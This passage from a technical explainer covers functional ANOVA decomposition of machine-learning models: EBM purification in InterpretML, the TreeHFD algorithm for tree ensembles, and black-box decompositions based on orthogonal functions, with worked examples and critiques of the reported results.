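| Modifier | $x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 0.5, 1.5 | 9% |
| No interaction | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1, 1 | 0% |
| Redundant | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 33% |
| Synergistic | $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 1.5, 1.5 | 5% |

The first formula is the logical AND, so it has main effects despite its name. The pure interaction is ±0.25 in every formula except the one without an interaction, where it is zero. But the main effects vary in strength, and are three times as large in the synergistic formula as in the first. On this reading, the original results suggest that forests do find interactions, and find them more readily when the variants involved also have strong main effects.

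However, the reinterpretation depends on the equal weights. If 10% of people carried each variant, independently of the other, the main effects would be 0.1 in the first formula and 1.1 in the synergistic one, eleven times as large. The pure interaction would still be the same in both. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the factor of three applies only to variants that half the population carries.

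### The purify function in InterpretML

InterpretML, the open-source Python package that provides the EBM, includes a purification function. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, version 0.6.2 (June 2024) moved the function from a folder of research code to the package's general utilities. The same release added support for tables of more than two inputs and for models that predict more than two classes. Version 0.6.9 (January 2025) fixed a memory leak in the function.

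InterpretML's *purify* takes two arrays, the scores in a table and the weights of its cells. It returns the purified table, a list of the lower-order tables it extracted, and a constant. For a pair table, the list contains two main effects, already centred. By default the tolerance is zero, and the function stops when the purity no longer improves. This is a sensible rule for correlated inputs because it does not depend on a particular rate of convergence. A user can set a higher tolerance to save time, but the result will be less pure.

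The function also processes the dimensions in random order, unless the user turns this off, to avoid favouring whichever comes first. In most tables the order doesn't affect the limit, but it does when some cells have zero weight and the decomposition is not unique. For example, if two bits always agree, starting with the rows assigns the whole of AND to the first bit, while starting with the columns assigns it to the second. Two runs may therefore give different plots, and the weights are a more likely cause than a software bug.

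With several classes, the function also shifts the scores in each cell so that they sum to zero across the classes. This does not change the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the classes' scores.

*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) noted that EBMs do not purify their interactions during training. Because *purify* works on arrays rather than on a model, the user must put the results back into the model by adding the extracted main effects to the model's own and the extracted constants to its constant. If an EBM uses different bins for pairs than for single inputs, the user must also map one set of bins onto the other. Plotting the purified pair table beside the old main effects would be worse than doing nothing, because the two no longer add up to the model's predictions.

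### Where the weights come from

Purification requires a weight for every cell, so the analyst has to estimate how the inputs are distributed. An EBM already stores the total weight of the training examples in each cell of its pair tables, and these totals are the natural choice for describing the model on its training population. For a different population, the analyst can count how many of its inputs fall in each cell, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes.

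The three estimators that Lengerich and colleagues tried can give quite different answers in small samples. Suppose we have 20 observations of the two bits, eight in each cell where the bits agree and two in each cell where they differ. With the empirical weights, 0.4 and 0.1, the interaction accounts for 17% of the variance of AND. Laplace weights, if we take them to mean one extra observation per cell, are 9/24 and 3/24. They lower the correlation between the bits from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the interaction's share to 20%. With uniform weights, the share is 33%.

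Large tables make the choice of weights harder. With 32 bins per input, a pair table has 1,024 cells. If the dataset has 1,000 rows, adding one observation to each cell gives more than half of the total weight to the uniform distribution, which includes combinations that cannot occur. Using the empirical frequencies alone leaves many cells with no weight. The row and column conditions then do not constrain the interaction's values in those cells, although a plot will still colour them. An analyst can grey out the empty cells, merge rare bins before purifying, or compare the curves under two sets of weights and trust only the patterns that appear in both.

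The tables and the weights are impractical for interactions among many inputs. A tree with six levels of splits can involve six inputs, and at 32 bins per input the table would have more than a billion cells, nearly all of them without data. Ensembles of deep trees therefore require methods that estimate the components directly from a sample, without building every table or estimating the density.

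## Decomposing a tree ensemble from a data sample

TreeHFD estimates the components of a tree ensemble from its trees and a sample of inputs, without needing a known input density. Bénard presented the algorithm at NeurIPS in 2025. It works on boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors left by earlier ones, and on random forests, whose trees are usually deeper and are each trained on a random resample of the training data. To avoid enormous tables, TreeHFD decomposes one tree at a time, on a grid no finer than that tree's splits, and normally keeps only main effects and pairwise interactions.

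The ensemble is a sum $T(X) = \sum_\ell T_\ell(X)$, where $T_\ell$ is the output of tree $\ell$ multiplied by its weight in the ensemble, so TreeHFD can decompose each tree separately and then add up the components.

### One tree, step by step

Suppose a tree predicts the monthly rent of a flat in hundreds of euros. It returns 10 if the floor area is below 50 m². For larger flats, it returns 20 if there are fewer than three rooms and 40 otherwise. We have a sample of ten flats.

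The first step is to collect the split points, which are 50 m² for area and three for the number of rooms. Extending each split across the whole range of the other input gives a grid of four cells, although the tree has only three leaves. Bénard calls this grid the Cartesian tree partition.

| | Fewer than 3 rooms | 3 rooms or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m² | 10 (4 flats) | 10 (1 flat) |
| 50 m² or more | 20 (1 flat) | 40 (4 flats) |

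Each component then gets one unknown coefficient per cell of its part of the grid. The coefficients are a constant $c$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for small and large areas, $b_1$ and $b_2$ for few and many rooms, and $d_{11}, d_{12}, d_{21}, d_{22}$ for the interaction, where the first index refers to area.

TreeHFD chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$L_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(T_\ell(X_i) - \sum_S g_S(X_{i,S})\Big)^2 + \sum_S \sum_{j\in S}\sum_A p_A\,\bar g_{S,A}^{\,2}.$$

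The first part is the error in reproducing the tree on the sample. The second measures how far the components are from hierarchical orthogonality. For each component $g_S$ and each of its inputs $j$, the slices $A$ are the cells formed by the other inputs in $S$. Each slice contains a share $p_A$ of the sample, and $\bar g_{S,A}$ is the component's average there. A main effect has no other inputs, so its only slice is the whole sample, and orthogonality requires its mean to be zero.

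Every squared term corresponds to one equation that should hold. For the ten flats, after merging those in the same cell, there are ten equations:

| Purpose | Equation | Weight of its squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the tree: small, few rooms | $c + a_1 + b_1 + d_{11} = 10$ | 0.4 |
| Reproduce the tree: small, many rooms | $c + a_1 + b_2 + d_{12} = 10$ | 0.1 |
| Reproduce the tree: large, few rooms | $c + a_2 + b_1 + d_{21} = 20$ | 0.1 |
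| Reproduce the tree: large, many rooms | $c + a_2 + b_2 + d_{22} = 40$ | 0.4 |
| Area effect averages zero | $0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| Rooms effect averages zero | $0.5b_1 + 0.5b_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| Interaction averages zero for small flats | $0.8d_{11} + 0.2d_{12} = 0$ | 0.5 |
| Interaction averages zero for large flats | $0.2d_{21} + 0.8d_{22} = 0$ | 0.5 |
| Interaction averages zero for few rooms | $0.8d_{11} + 0.2d_{21} = 0$ | 0.5 |
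| Interaction averages zero for many rooms | $0.2d_{12} + 0.8d_{22} = 0$ | 0.5 |

One of the last four equations follows from the other three, so there are nine independent equations for nine unknowns. The solution is a constant of 23, area effects of −10 and +10, room effects of −5 and +5, and interaction values of +2, −8, −8 and +2. A large flat with many rooms gets 23 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 40, which is the correct value. Mass-moving would converge to the same numbers if we used the sample frequencies as weights.

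A tree that splits on three or more inputs may contain interactions that pairs can't express, and then the reproduction equations cannot all hold. Even then, the two parts of the loss can be minimized together. Any sum of one-input and two-input tables can be purified without changing its predictions, so the best-fitting sum has a version that satisfies all the orthogonality equations. The relative weight of the two parts therefore doesn't affect the minimum. For the same reason, it is harmless that the paper's theoretical loss mistakenly weights each slice by $p_A^2$, while the sample loss converges to one with weight $p_A$.

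The loss uses only the inputs and the tree's output for them, not the observed outcomes, so an analyst could in principle fit TreeHFD to inputs from another population, such as the specialist clinic's patients.

### Cells without data

A grid is finer than the leaves of its tree, so some of its cells may contain no observations. The coefficients of these empty cells do not appear in the loss, so TreeHFD sets each one afterwards to the value of the largest neighbouring cell that contains data.

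The components need not add up to the tree's output in an empty cell. Suppose the sample lacked the one small flat with three or more rooms. The three remaining cells fit an additive rule, in which a large area adds 10 and having three or more rooms adds 20, so the interaction is zero in all of them. TreeHFD copies this zero into the empty cell. For a small flat with three or more rooms, the components add up to 30, while the tree still returns 10. Anyone who uses the decomposition to explain predictions for unusual inputs should check the sum against the model's output.

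Empty cells are also the reason to decompose each tree separately. A tree with six levels of splits has at most 63 split points. If these are spread evenly over six inputs, they divide each input into about 11 intervals, so a pair table has roughly 130 cells. A hundred such trees can have 6,300 split points, and merging their grids could give more than a million cells per pair, nearly all empty in a sample of a few thousand.

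### What Bénard proves

Bénard's theorems assume that the inputs fill a box and that their joint density stays between two positive constants, as in the theorem of Stone and Hooker. Each tree then has exactly one decomposition into components that are constant on the cells of its grid and average to zero over the required slices. In effect, TreeHFD replaces the input density with its average over each cell, so only the cell probabilities matter.

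Because the grid is finite, the decomposition is unique as long as every cell has positive probability. This covers correlated Gaussian inputs, even though they are unbounded. A grid cell can be empty even when every leaf of a tree contains data. Bénard's argument that the density may be zero in places therefore fails, because it relies only on every leaf containing at least one data point. In the earlier example of two separate squares, either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone identifies the square. A tree could split first on an unrelated third input, then on $X_1$ in one branch and on $X_2$ in the other, returning −1 for the lower square and +1 for the upper. All four leaves would contain data, but the decomposition would not be unique.

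Linear dependence among the inputs violates the density assumption too. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* acknowledges this for two image datasets, where it computes thousands of input scores from only 768 numbers. TreeHFD still selected few irrelevant inputs there, but the theorems do not explain why.

If every tree is the sum of a function of the inputs in one set and a function of the inputs in another, any component whose inputs do not all belong to one of these sets is zero. An input that no tree splits on therefore has no component, and trees with a single split produce no interactions. The condition must hold for each tree separately, so the theorem does not apply when interactions in different trees cancel each other.

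The same paper on image models gives an example with a redundant input. The outcome was zero for $x_1$ below 0.5 and rose linearly above it, while $x_2$ was a noisy function of $x_1$ that fell linearly to zero at 0.5. A linear model explained 80% of the variance with $x_1$ alone and 94% with both inputs. Boosted trees decomposed with TreeHFD explained 99%, and the component of $x_2$ was almost zero. This is mostly because the trees could fit the bend in $x_1$, so splitting on $x_2$ would have improved the fit very little, though the paper attributes the result to the orthogonality constraints. Decomposing the two-input linear model would have returned its two sloping lines, since that model computes their sum.

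For a fixed ensemble, the estimated components converge in probability to those of the tree-by-tree decomposition as the sample grows. This theorem requires that the sample be independent of the training data and that interactions be included up to the depth of the trees. Bénard's experiments meet neither condition, since they reuse the training data and keep only pairwise interactions in trees with six levels.

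**Orthogonality.** Within one tree, the covariance between an interaction and the main effects of its inputs is exactly zero, but this is no longer guaranteed once we add up trees with different grids. In the rent example, the interaction is −8 for a large flat with few rooms and +2 for one with many. Suppose that two of the five large flats have less than 80 m², one with few rooms and one with many, and that the other three all have many rooms. The interaction then averages −3 over the two smaller flats and +2 over the other three. The first tree's equations only require the average over all five to be zero, which it is. But if a second tree splits on area at 80 m², its main effect of area has a correlation of 0.33 with the first tree's interaction.

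Bénard bounds the resulting covariance by a quantity proportional to the largest change in the density within any grid cell. The correlation shrinks as the grids become fine enough for the density to be nearly constant in each cell. The problem does not arise with binary inputs, because a single split separates the two values.

**Accuracy for the underlying relationship.** Another theorem compares the components with those of the true regression function, the average outcome for given inputs. The squared error of each component is at most a constant times the model's squared error, plus a term that depends on how much the density varies within cells. The constant from the proof is too large for the bound to be useful for a particular model. With six inputs and a density between half and twice the uniform one, it is about $10^{75}$. The bound still implies that the components converge to the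 true ones when both terms go to zero. Bénard derives this convergence for ensembles that become accurate as the training data grow, under further conditions. One is that the trees keep getting deeper, which rules out boosting with a fixed depth.

### Settings and cost

The main setting is the maximum number of inputs per component, which is two by default. Bénard's formulation allows more, but treehfd, the Python package that implements the algorithm, accepts only one or two. The package collects every pair of inputs that occurs together on a path through a tree, unless the user supplies a list of pairs.

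Two further settings in the paper make deep trees manageable. The first prunes all splits below a chosen level and averages the tree's predictions within the resulting larger cells, which changes the tree that TreeHFD decomposes. The second, called *depth_variable* in the package, leaves the tree intact but takes the inputs for the components only from its upper levels. Its default is the full depth, and lowering it greatly speeds up the computation for deep trees.

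The time to build the equations grows linearly with the sample size. The time to solve them depends on the number of coefficients, which grows exponentially with tree depth. In the worst case, every split of a full tree uses a different input. A tree with six levels then has 63 main effects and 258 pairs of inputs that share a path. Together these need 1,158 coefficients, besides the constant. A tree with ten levels needs 34,822. The total number of inputs in the dataset has no direct effect, because a shallow tree can use only a few of them. For 100 boosted trees, 5,000 rows and six inputs, the calculation took less than a minute on an ordinary six-core computer.

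The package reads the structure of models trained with XGBoost, including its random forests but not boosted forests. For classifiers, it decomposes the log-odds, separately for each class if there are several. The analyst has to convert each categorical variable to columns of zeros and ones, one per category. This spreads the variable's effect over several columns, so the analyst then has to add their components together. The uniqueness problem also returns if a tree splits on all the columns of one variable, because those columns always sum to 1.

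### A test with known components

Bénard tested TreeHFD on the six-input Gaussian example from earlier, $\sin(2\pi X_1) + X_1X_2 + X_3X_4$ with correlations of 0.5. The exact components follow from the formulas for the Gaussian product. Each of the ten repetitions used 5,000 training observations, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and XGBoost with 100 trees of up to six levels. The noise makes up about 6% of the outcome's variance, so no model could explain more than about 94%. XGBoost explained 90%. The retained components left out 2% of the variance of XGBoost's output.

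The table gives the mean squared error of each component on new data, next to the variance of the true component. An estimate of zero everywhere would have an error equal to that variance.

| Component | True variance | Error with XGBoost | Error with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| $X_2$ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $X_3$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| $X_4$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
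| $X_5$ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| $X_1$ with $X_2$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| $X_3$ with $X_4$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Any other pair | 0 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

The errors with XGBoost are below a tenth of the variance for every nonzero component, but with the random forest, the error for the interaction of $X_3$ and $X_4$ is almost two thirds of its variance. Bénard attributes this to forests choosing each split by looking at one input at a time, which makes it hard to find an effect that appears only after a second split. The errors are measured against the true function, so they include the model's own errors, and even a perfect decomposition of this forest would have shown a poor interaction.

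The total error over all components fell from 1.94 with 100 observations to 0.55 with 1,000, 0.21 with 5,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. Estimating every component as zero would give 2.68, so the plots from 100 observations would have been of little use. Bénard takes the decline as support for the convergence theorem, but the theorem concerns a fixed model, and here each larger sample also trained a better model. Keeping the model fixed and enlarging only the sample for TreeHFD would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the better model.

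Tree depth mattered little beyond three levels. With 5,000 observations, the total error was 1.49 for trees with one level, which cannot represent interactions, and 0.34 for trees with two. It stayed between 0.19 and 0.26 for three to seven levels. Shallow trees are therefore a reasonable choice if the components are the main interest, especially since they also take the least computation to decompose.

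### Real datasets

On real data the true components are unknown, so Bénard measured how well the retained components reproduce an XGBoost model and how close they are to orthogonal. The residual in the table is the mean squared difference between the model's output and the sum of the components, divided by the output's variance. The last column gives the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects, counting only interactions with at least 1% of the variance.

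| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Outcome variance explained by the model | Residual | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,176 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 5 | 95% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Bike Sharing | 17,389 | 8 | 87% | 3% | 0.004 |
| Housing | 20,640 | 8 | 83% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.003 |
| Nutrition | 2,278 | 7 | 20% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Parkinson | 5,875 | 19 | 96% | 1% | 0.07 |
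| Power Plant | 9,568 | 4 | 97% | 0.1% | no such interaction |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 92% | 1% | no such interaction |

The residuals range from 0.1% to 3%, although the trees could contain interactions of up to six inputs. A 3% residual is still noticeable in individual predictions, because it corresponds to a typical error of about 17% of the output's standard deviation. The correlations are small, but the later paper on image models overstates this by reporting that all of them are below 5%, when the correlation for Parkinson is 0.07.

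The Nutrition model explained only 20% of the variance of its outcome on held-out data. TreeHFD still reproduced this model, including its overfitting, as closely as it reproduced the Bike Sharing model, which predicted much better.

The components themselves are often easy to interpret. For the California housing data, the main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, and the interaction of longitude and latitude accounts for only 4% of the variance. In the bike data, the main effect of the hour has peaks at the start and end of the working day. An interaction with the day of the week moves the peak to midday at weekends. (TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP scores for trees, gave noisier curves on every dataset.)

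*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) provides an independent check. It derives a closed formula for inputs with finitely many values and compares it with TreeHFD on XGBoost models of 100 two-level trees, trained on 10,000 observations with 2 to 10 inputs. Both methods reproduced the models perfectly, as expected when no tree can involve more than two inputs. The largest average product of a component with one of its lower-order components was below $10^{-15}$ for the formula and between 0.0002 and 0.009 for TreeHFD. The two methods gave nearly the same main effects. The discretisation thus had a measurable but small effect in these models.

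### Ensembles that are not sums of trees

TreeHFD requires access to the trees, which some proprietary software does not provide, and a model whose prediction is a sum of the trees' outputs. A causal forest, which estimates how the effect of a treatment varies with people's characteristics, does not make predictions this way. For each person, it uses all the trees to find similar people, then divides the covariance of treatment and outcome among them by the variance of treatment. Because it pools information across the trees before dividing, its estimate is not a sum of ratios from separate trees.

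*Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) describes two ways around this. One is to train boosted trees to imitate the forest's predictions, then decompose the boosted trees. The other, CausalTreeHFD, calculates the ratio within each tree and averages the results, after pruning leaves with fewer than about 20 observations so that the denominator is not zero. Patinier and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions for causal forests, the CausalTreeHFD components converge to those of the true treatment effect as the data grow. Both methods decompose a substitute for the original forest, so the analyst should first check that the two give similar predictions.

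## Decomposing any model from its inputs and outputs

An analyst can decompose a model using only a sample of input rows and the model's output for each row. This works for neural networks, which have no trees to analyze, and for commercial models whose suppliers provide only predictions. The methods fit a sum of simple functions to the outputs by least squares, and they differ mainly in how they keep lower-order effects out of the interaction terms.

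### Grids and purpose-built functions

Hooker's original method works on a grid. The analyst picks, say, ten values of each input, queries the model at every combination, and weights each combination by an estimate of the input density. A least-squares fit with orthogonality constraints then gives each component's value at each grid point. The grid grows from 1,000 points with three inputs to 100 million with eight, at which point the components together have $11^8$, or about 214 million, unknown values. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* calls the method potentially prohibitive even for a moderate number of variables.

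*functionalANOVA* (2019), an R function that implements a weighted version, keeps the grid small by covering only the inputs that the user names. By default it uses ten grid values per input and two rows from the data, presumably to fill in the remaining inputs. The user has to supply the function that estimates the weights, since there is no default.

In *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013) replace the grid with functions that are pure by construction. They start with a few functions of each input, such as polynomials, that have mean zero and are orthogonal to one another. For each pair of inputs, they multiply a function of one by a function of the other, then subtract the combination of simpler functions that makes the result orthogonal to all the simpler functions. This is a version of the Gram-Schmidt procedure from linear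 algebra.

For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.5 and polynomials up to degree two, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes

$$x_1x_2 - 0.5 - 0.4(x_1^2-1) - 0.4(x_2^2-1),$$

which is the pure interaction derived earlier. If the one-input polynomials stop at degree one, there are no squares to subtract. The procedure then returns $x_1x_2 - 0.5$, which still contains part of both main effects. The pair functions are therefore only as pure as the one-input functions are flexible.

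With $L$ functions per input, a component of $k$ inputs needs $L^k$ coefficients. For eight inputs and $L=5$, main effects need 40 coefficients, pairs 700 and triples 7,000, for a total of 7,740. Including every interaction would bring the total to about 1.7 million. Chastaing and colleagues consider the full set infeasible for more than four inputs, and they use only main effects and pairs in their experiments.

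Selecting a few of the candidate functions helps. One test used a model with three Gaussian inputs, two of them correlated at 0.6, and had 330 candidate functions but only 300 model evaluations. A greedy algorithm that adds and drops functions one at a time kept about six on average and took 12 seconds, while the Lasso kept about 153 and took 168 seconds. Both methods estimated the components with the same mean squared error.

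### A closed form for categorical inputs

The subtraction step is unnecessary when the inputs are categorical. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* writes down pure functions directly, by taking a pattern of signs and dividing it by the probability of each combination. Here is the function for a pair of bits that agree 80% of the time:

| Inputs | Probability | Sign | Sign divided by probability | Probability times that value |
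|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | +1 | +2.5 | +1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | +1 | +2.5 | +1 |

Averaging multiplies each value by its probability, which undoes the division and leaves only the signs. If we fix either bit at 0 or 1, the two remaining signs are +1 and −1, so they cancel and the average is zero. This makes the function orthogonal to every function of one bit. The argument doesn't depend on the values 0.4 and 0.1, so it works for any four positive probabilities.

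For inputs with more categories, each sign pattern compares one category with the last. If $\ell_i$ is the last category of input $i$ and $z_i$ is any other, the function for a subset $S$ is

$$\phi_S^{z}(x) = \frac{1}{p_S(x_S)}\prod_{i\in S}\big(\mathbf{1}\{x_i=z_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_i=\ell_i\}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $p_S$ is the probability of the combination $x_S$. An input with three categories gets two such functions and one with four gets three, so their interaction gets six. With the constant, this makes 12 functions for a table of 12 cells. The counts always match in this way, and if every combination can occur, each prediction function has exactly one set of coefficients.

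To find the coefficients, we multiply the sum of functions by each $\phi$ in turn and take expectations. This gives the linear system

$$\Gamma c = \mu, \qquad \Gamma_{ab} = E[\phi_a\phi_b], \qquad \mu_a = E[f\phi_a].$$

For the logical AND of the two bits, the functions for the single bits are +2 at 0 and −2 at 1, because each value has probability one half. The system is then

$$c_\emptyset = 0.4, \qquad 4c_1 + 2.4c_2 = -0.8, \qquad 2.4c_1 + 4c_2 = -0.8, \qquad 25c_{12} = 1.$$

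The solution is $c_1 = c_2 = -0.125$ and $c_{12} = 0.04$. Multiplying each coefficient by its function gives the same components that purification reached only in the limit of many passes.

The right-hand side of the last equation is the sum of AND's four outputs with alternating signs, $0-0-0+1$, which doesn't involve the probabilities. The probabilities enter through the 25, which is the sum of the four reciprocals $1/p$, and through the function itself. The interaction of any two bits at each combination is therefore inversely proportional to that combination's probability, so it is largest where the data are rarest.

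The functions have a closed form, but the analyst still has to solve a system of equations for their coefficients. If the inputs are independent, the system splits into a separate small block for each subset. Otherwise, functions for different subsets can be correlated, as the 2.4 in the example shows, and their coefficients have to be solved for together. The paper puts the practical limit for solving the whole system at about 10,000 combinations.

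### When few combinations occur

Real datasets usually have far fewer rows than possible combinations of input values. If only $r$ distinct combinations occur, $r$ functions are enough to reproduce any model on them. The paper chooses these functions with a greedy algorithm that considers the constant first, then functions of single inputs, then functions of pairs. The algorithm keeps a function only if no linear combination of those already kept reproduces it on the observed rows. It stops when it has kept $r$ functions or reached a smaller limit set by the user.

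This order favours simple components, but the algorithm doesn't use the model's output to choose between them. Among the pairs, it will therefore keep a useless function that comes early and may run out of budget before it reaches an important one. One proposed alternative is a Lasso on all functions up to a chosen order, which would take the output into account.

Empty cells cause a more serious problem. If the combination (1,1) never occurs, the remaining signs sum to −1, so the pair function no longer has mean zero. The paper's proof of orthogonality does not account for this, although the paper claims the result for any support. In a 3 × 3 table that lacks only the combination of both inputs' last categories, the algorithm keeps three pair functions, and none of them is pure. The functions for single inputs are unaffected, because every category in the data has a positive probability.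 An analyst who includes pair functions should check their row and column means and purify the functions if necessary.

### Tests on categorical data

In the Car Evaluation and Nursery datasets, every combination of categories occurs equally often, so the inputs are independent. Dividing each component's value equally among its inputs therefore gives the exact SHAP scores. The researchers used this to check their method against KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores for any model by filling in unknown inputs from a background sample, in this case 200 rows. They trained a random forest on Car Evaluation (six inputs, 1,728 combinations) and a neural network on Nursery (eight inputs, 12,960 combinations). The full decomposition took 0.5 seconds for the forest and 54 seconds for the network.

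*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* reports that the two sets of scores agree. Most of the differences are small, but the largest mean squared difference for one input and one class is 0.029 on Car Evaluation and 0.044 on Nursery. These correspond to typical differences of 0.17 and 0.21, which are large if the outputs are probabilities. A random background of 200 rows should cause differences of no more than about 0.07. A background that didn't represent the whole grid could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

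The Mushrooms dataset has 22 inputs with about $10^{14}$ possible combinations, of which it contains 8,124. The model, an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with up to five levels, classified every mushroom correctly. Main effects alone, with 86 functions, reproduced its output with a mean squared error of $10^{-15}$ in 0.3 seconds. The trees combine up to five inputs each, so this close match depends on which mushrooms are in the data, and the sum of main effects could differ widely from the model on other combinations. The most important inputs were odour, gill colour and spore print colour, as they were with TreeSHAP.

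Main effects did much worse on two datasets about games. Connect-4 contains 67,000 board positions described by 42 squares, and Dota2 contains 102,000 matches of a team video game with 113 inputs. The reconstruction $R^2$, the share of the variance of the model's output that the main effects reproduced, was 0.45 for a random forest on Connect-4 and 0.36 for a deep neural network on Dota2. The low value for Connect-4 is unsurprising, because the value of a piece depends on its neighbours. These fits took 10 and 23 seconds, but a larger fit on Connect-4 that included interactions took up to 40 minutes.

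The paper also gives relative errors of 13% for Connect-4 and 6% for Dota2, which look much better but are less informative than the reconstruction $R^2$. They appear to be the squared error divided by the mean square of the output, which includes the constant term. By that measure, predicting the average for every Dota2 match would already give an error of about 9%.

The largest test used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white. The model was a neural network with 97% accuracy, and the output decomposed was its probability for the digit 3. The researchers dropped pixels that never change, prioritized those with high variance, and considered interactions only between nearby pixels.

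| Functions | Time | Reconstruction $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 674 (main effects) | 10 seconds | 0.54 |
| 2,500 | 90 seconds | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 15 minutes | 0.86 |

For an image of an 8, pixels on the left that close its loops lowered the probability of a 3, while pixels on the right, which the two digits share, raised it. Nearby pixels clearly account for much of what the main effects miss, but the last step in the table overstates the improvement because $R^2$ was computed on the same 60,000 images used to fit the coefficients. Adding 5,000 functions unrelated to the output would raise $R^2$ from 0.83 to about 0.845 by chance, which is half of the gain. Computing $R^2$ on held-out images would separate real improvement from chance.

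### Polynomials divided by densities

For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with Legendre polynomials and the probabilities with densities. Legendre polynomials are a standard sequence on the interval from −1 to 1 that begins with $x$, $(3x^2-1)/2$ and $(5x^3-3x)/2$. Each has as much area above zero as below it, and the product of any two different ones also integrates to zero. If $\phi_m$ is the polynomial of degree $m$, scaled so that its square integrates to 1, the functions for a subset $S$ are

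$$\xi_S^{m}(x) = \text{constant} \times \frac{\prod_{j\in S}\phi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

with one function for each choice of degrees $m_j \geq 1$. Here $p_S$ is the joint density of the inputs in $S$.

The cancellation works as it did for the bits. Suppose two inputs have the density $(1+0.5x_1x_2)/4$ on the square from −1 to 1, so that they tend to have the same sign. The simplest pair function is then proportional to

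$$\frac{x_1x_2}{1+0.5x_1x_2}.$$

When we average the function over $x_2$ given $x_1$, the density cancels the denominator and leaves the integral of $x_1x_2/2$, which is zero. The function equals 0.67 at (1, 1) and −2 at (1, −1). The density is three times as high at (1, 1), so the function is again largest in magnitude where data are rare.

### Stable and unique coefficients

There are infinitely many of these functions, because the degrees have no limit, so matching the number of functions to the number of cells no longer proves anything. Ferrere and colleagues prove instead that the functions form a Riesz basis. This means that they can represent every function with finite variance, and that there are two positive constants for which

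$$C_{\min}\sum_k a_k^2 \;\leq\; E\Big[\Big(\sum_k a_k\xi_k(X)\Big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; C_{\max}\sum_k a_k^2$$

whatever the coefficients $a_k$. For an orthonormal basis, whose functions are orthogonal and have mean square 1, both constants are 1.

The lower bound implies that the coefficients are unique. If two sets of coefficients gave the same function, their difference would give the zero function, and the bound would force that difference to be zero. The bound also makes the coefficients stable. If the model's output changes by a mean square of $\varepsilon$, the squared changes in the coefficients sum to at most $\varepsilon/C_{\min}$.

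If two functions $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ each have mean square 1 and their product averages 0.9, the mean square of $a_1\xi_1 + a_2\xi_2$ is $a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 1.8a_1a_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 1.9 times $a_1^2 + a_2^2$. Because the lower constant is 0.1, the total squared error in the coefficients can be ten times the mean squared error in the output. If the average product were 1, the lower constant would be zero and the coefficients would no longer be unique. In an infinite family, every finite group of functions might have a positive lower constant while these constants shrink towards zero as the groups grow. A Riesz basis rules this out because one positive constant holds for all groups.

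The proof requires the box and the two density bounds from Stone and Hooker's theorem. It starts from the ordinary Legendre basis, which is orthonormal for a uniform weight on the box, and shows that dividing by the densities can be reversed. Dividing a function of $X_S$ by $p_S$ gives another function of $X_S$, so its Legendre expansion can contain terms for $S$ and its subsets but not for larger sets. The division can therefore be reversed by starting with the full set of inputs and working down to smaller subsets.

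We can also add the terms of a Riesz basis expansion in any order, so we can group all the terms for one subset $S$, and their sum is the component $f_S$. The theorem does not give the size of $C_{\min}$, which may be small when the inputs are strongly dependent. If it is small, the guarantee of stability is weak.

### The truncated estimator

In practice the analyst has to stop somewhere. Ferrere and colleagues keep components of up to $K$ inputs and polynomials of up to degree $M$ in each input, which leaves

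$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{d}{k}M^k$$

functions for $d$ inputs. With eight inputs and $M=10$, this is 81 for main effects, 2,881 with pairs and 58,881 with triples. With 81 inputs, adding the pairs raises the number from 811 to 324,811.

The estimator needs only the input rows and the model's outputs. It standardises each input and maps it to the interval from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent. It then estimates the density of each input, and of each pair if $K=2$, as a sum of Legendre polynomials whose coefficients are sample averages. It raises any density estimate below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to that threshold, so that no function divides by a negative number or one close to zero. Finally, it selects a subset of the functions, using a criterion that penalises larger subsets, and fits their coefficients by least squares.

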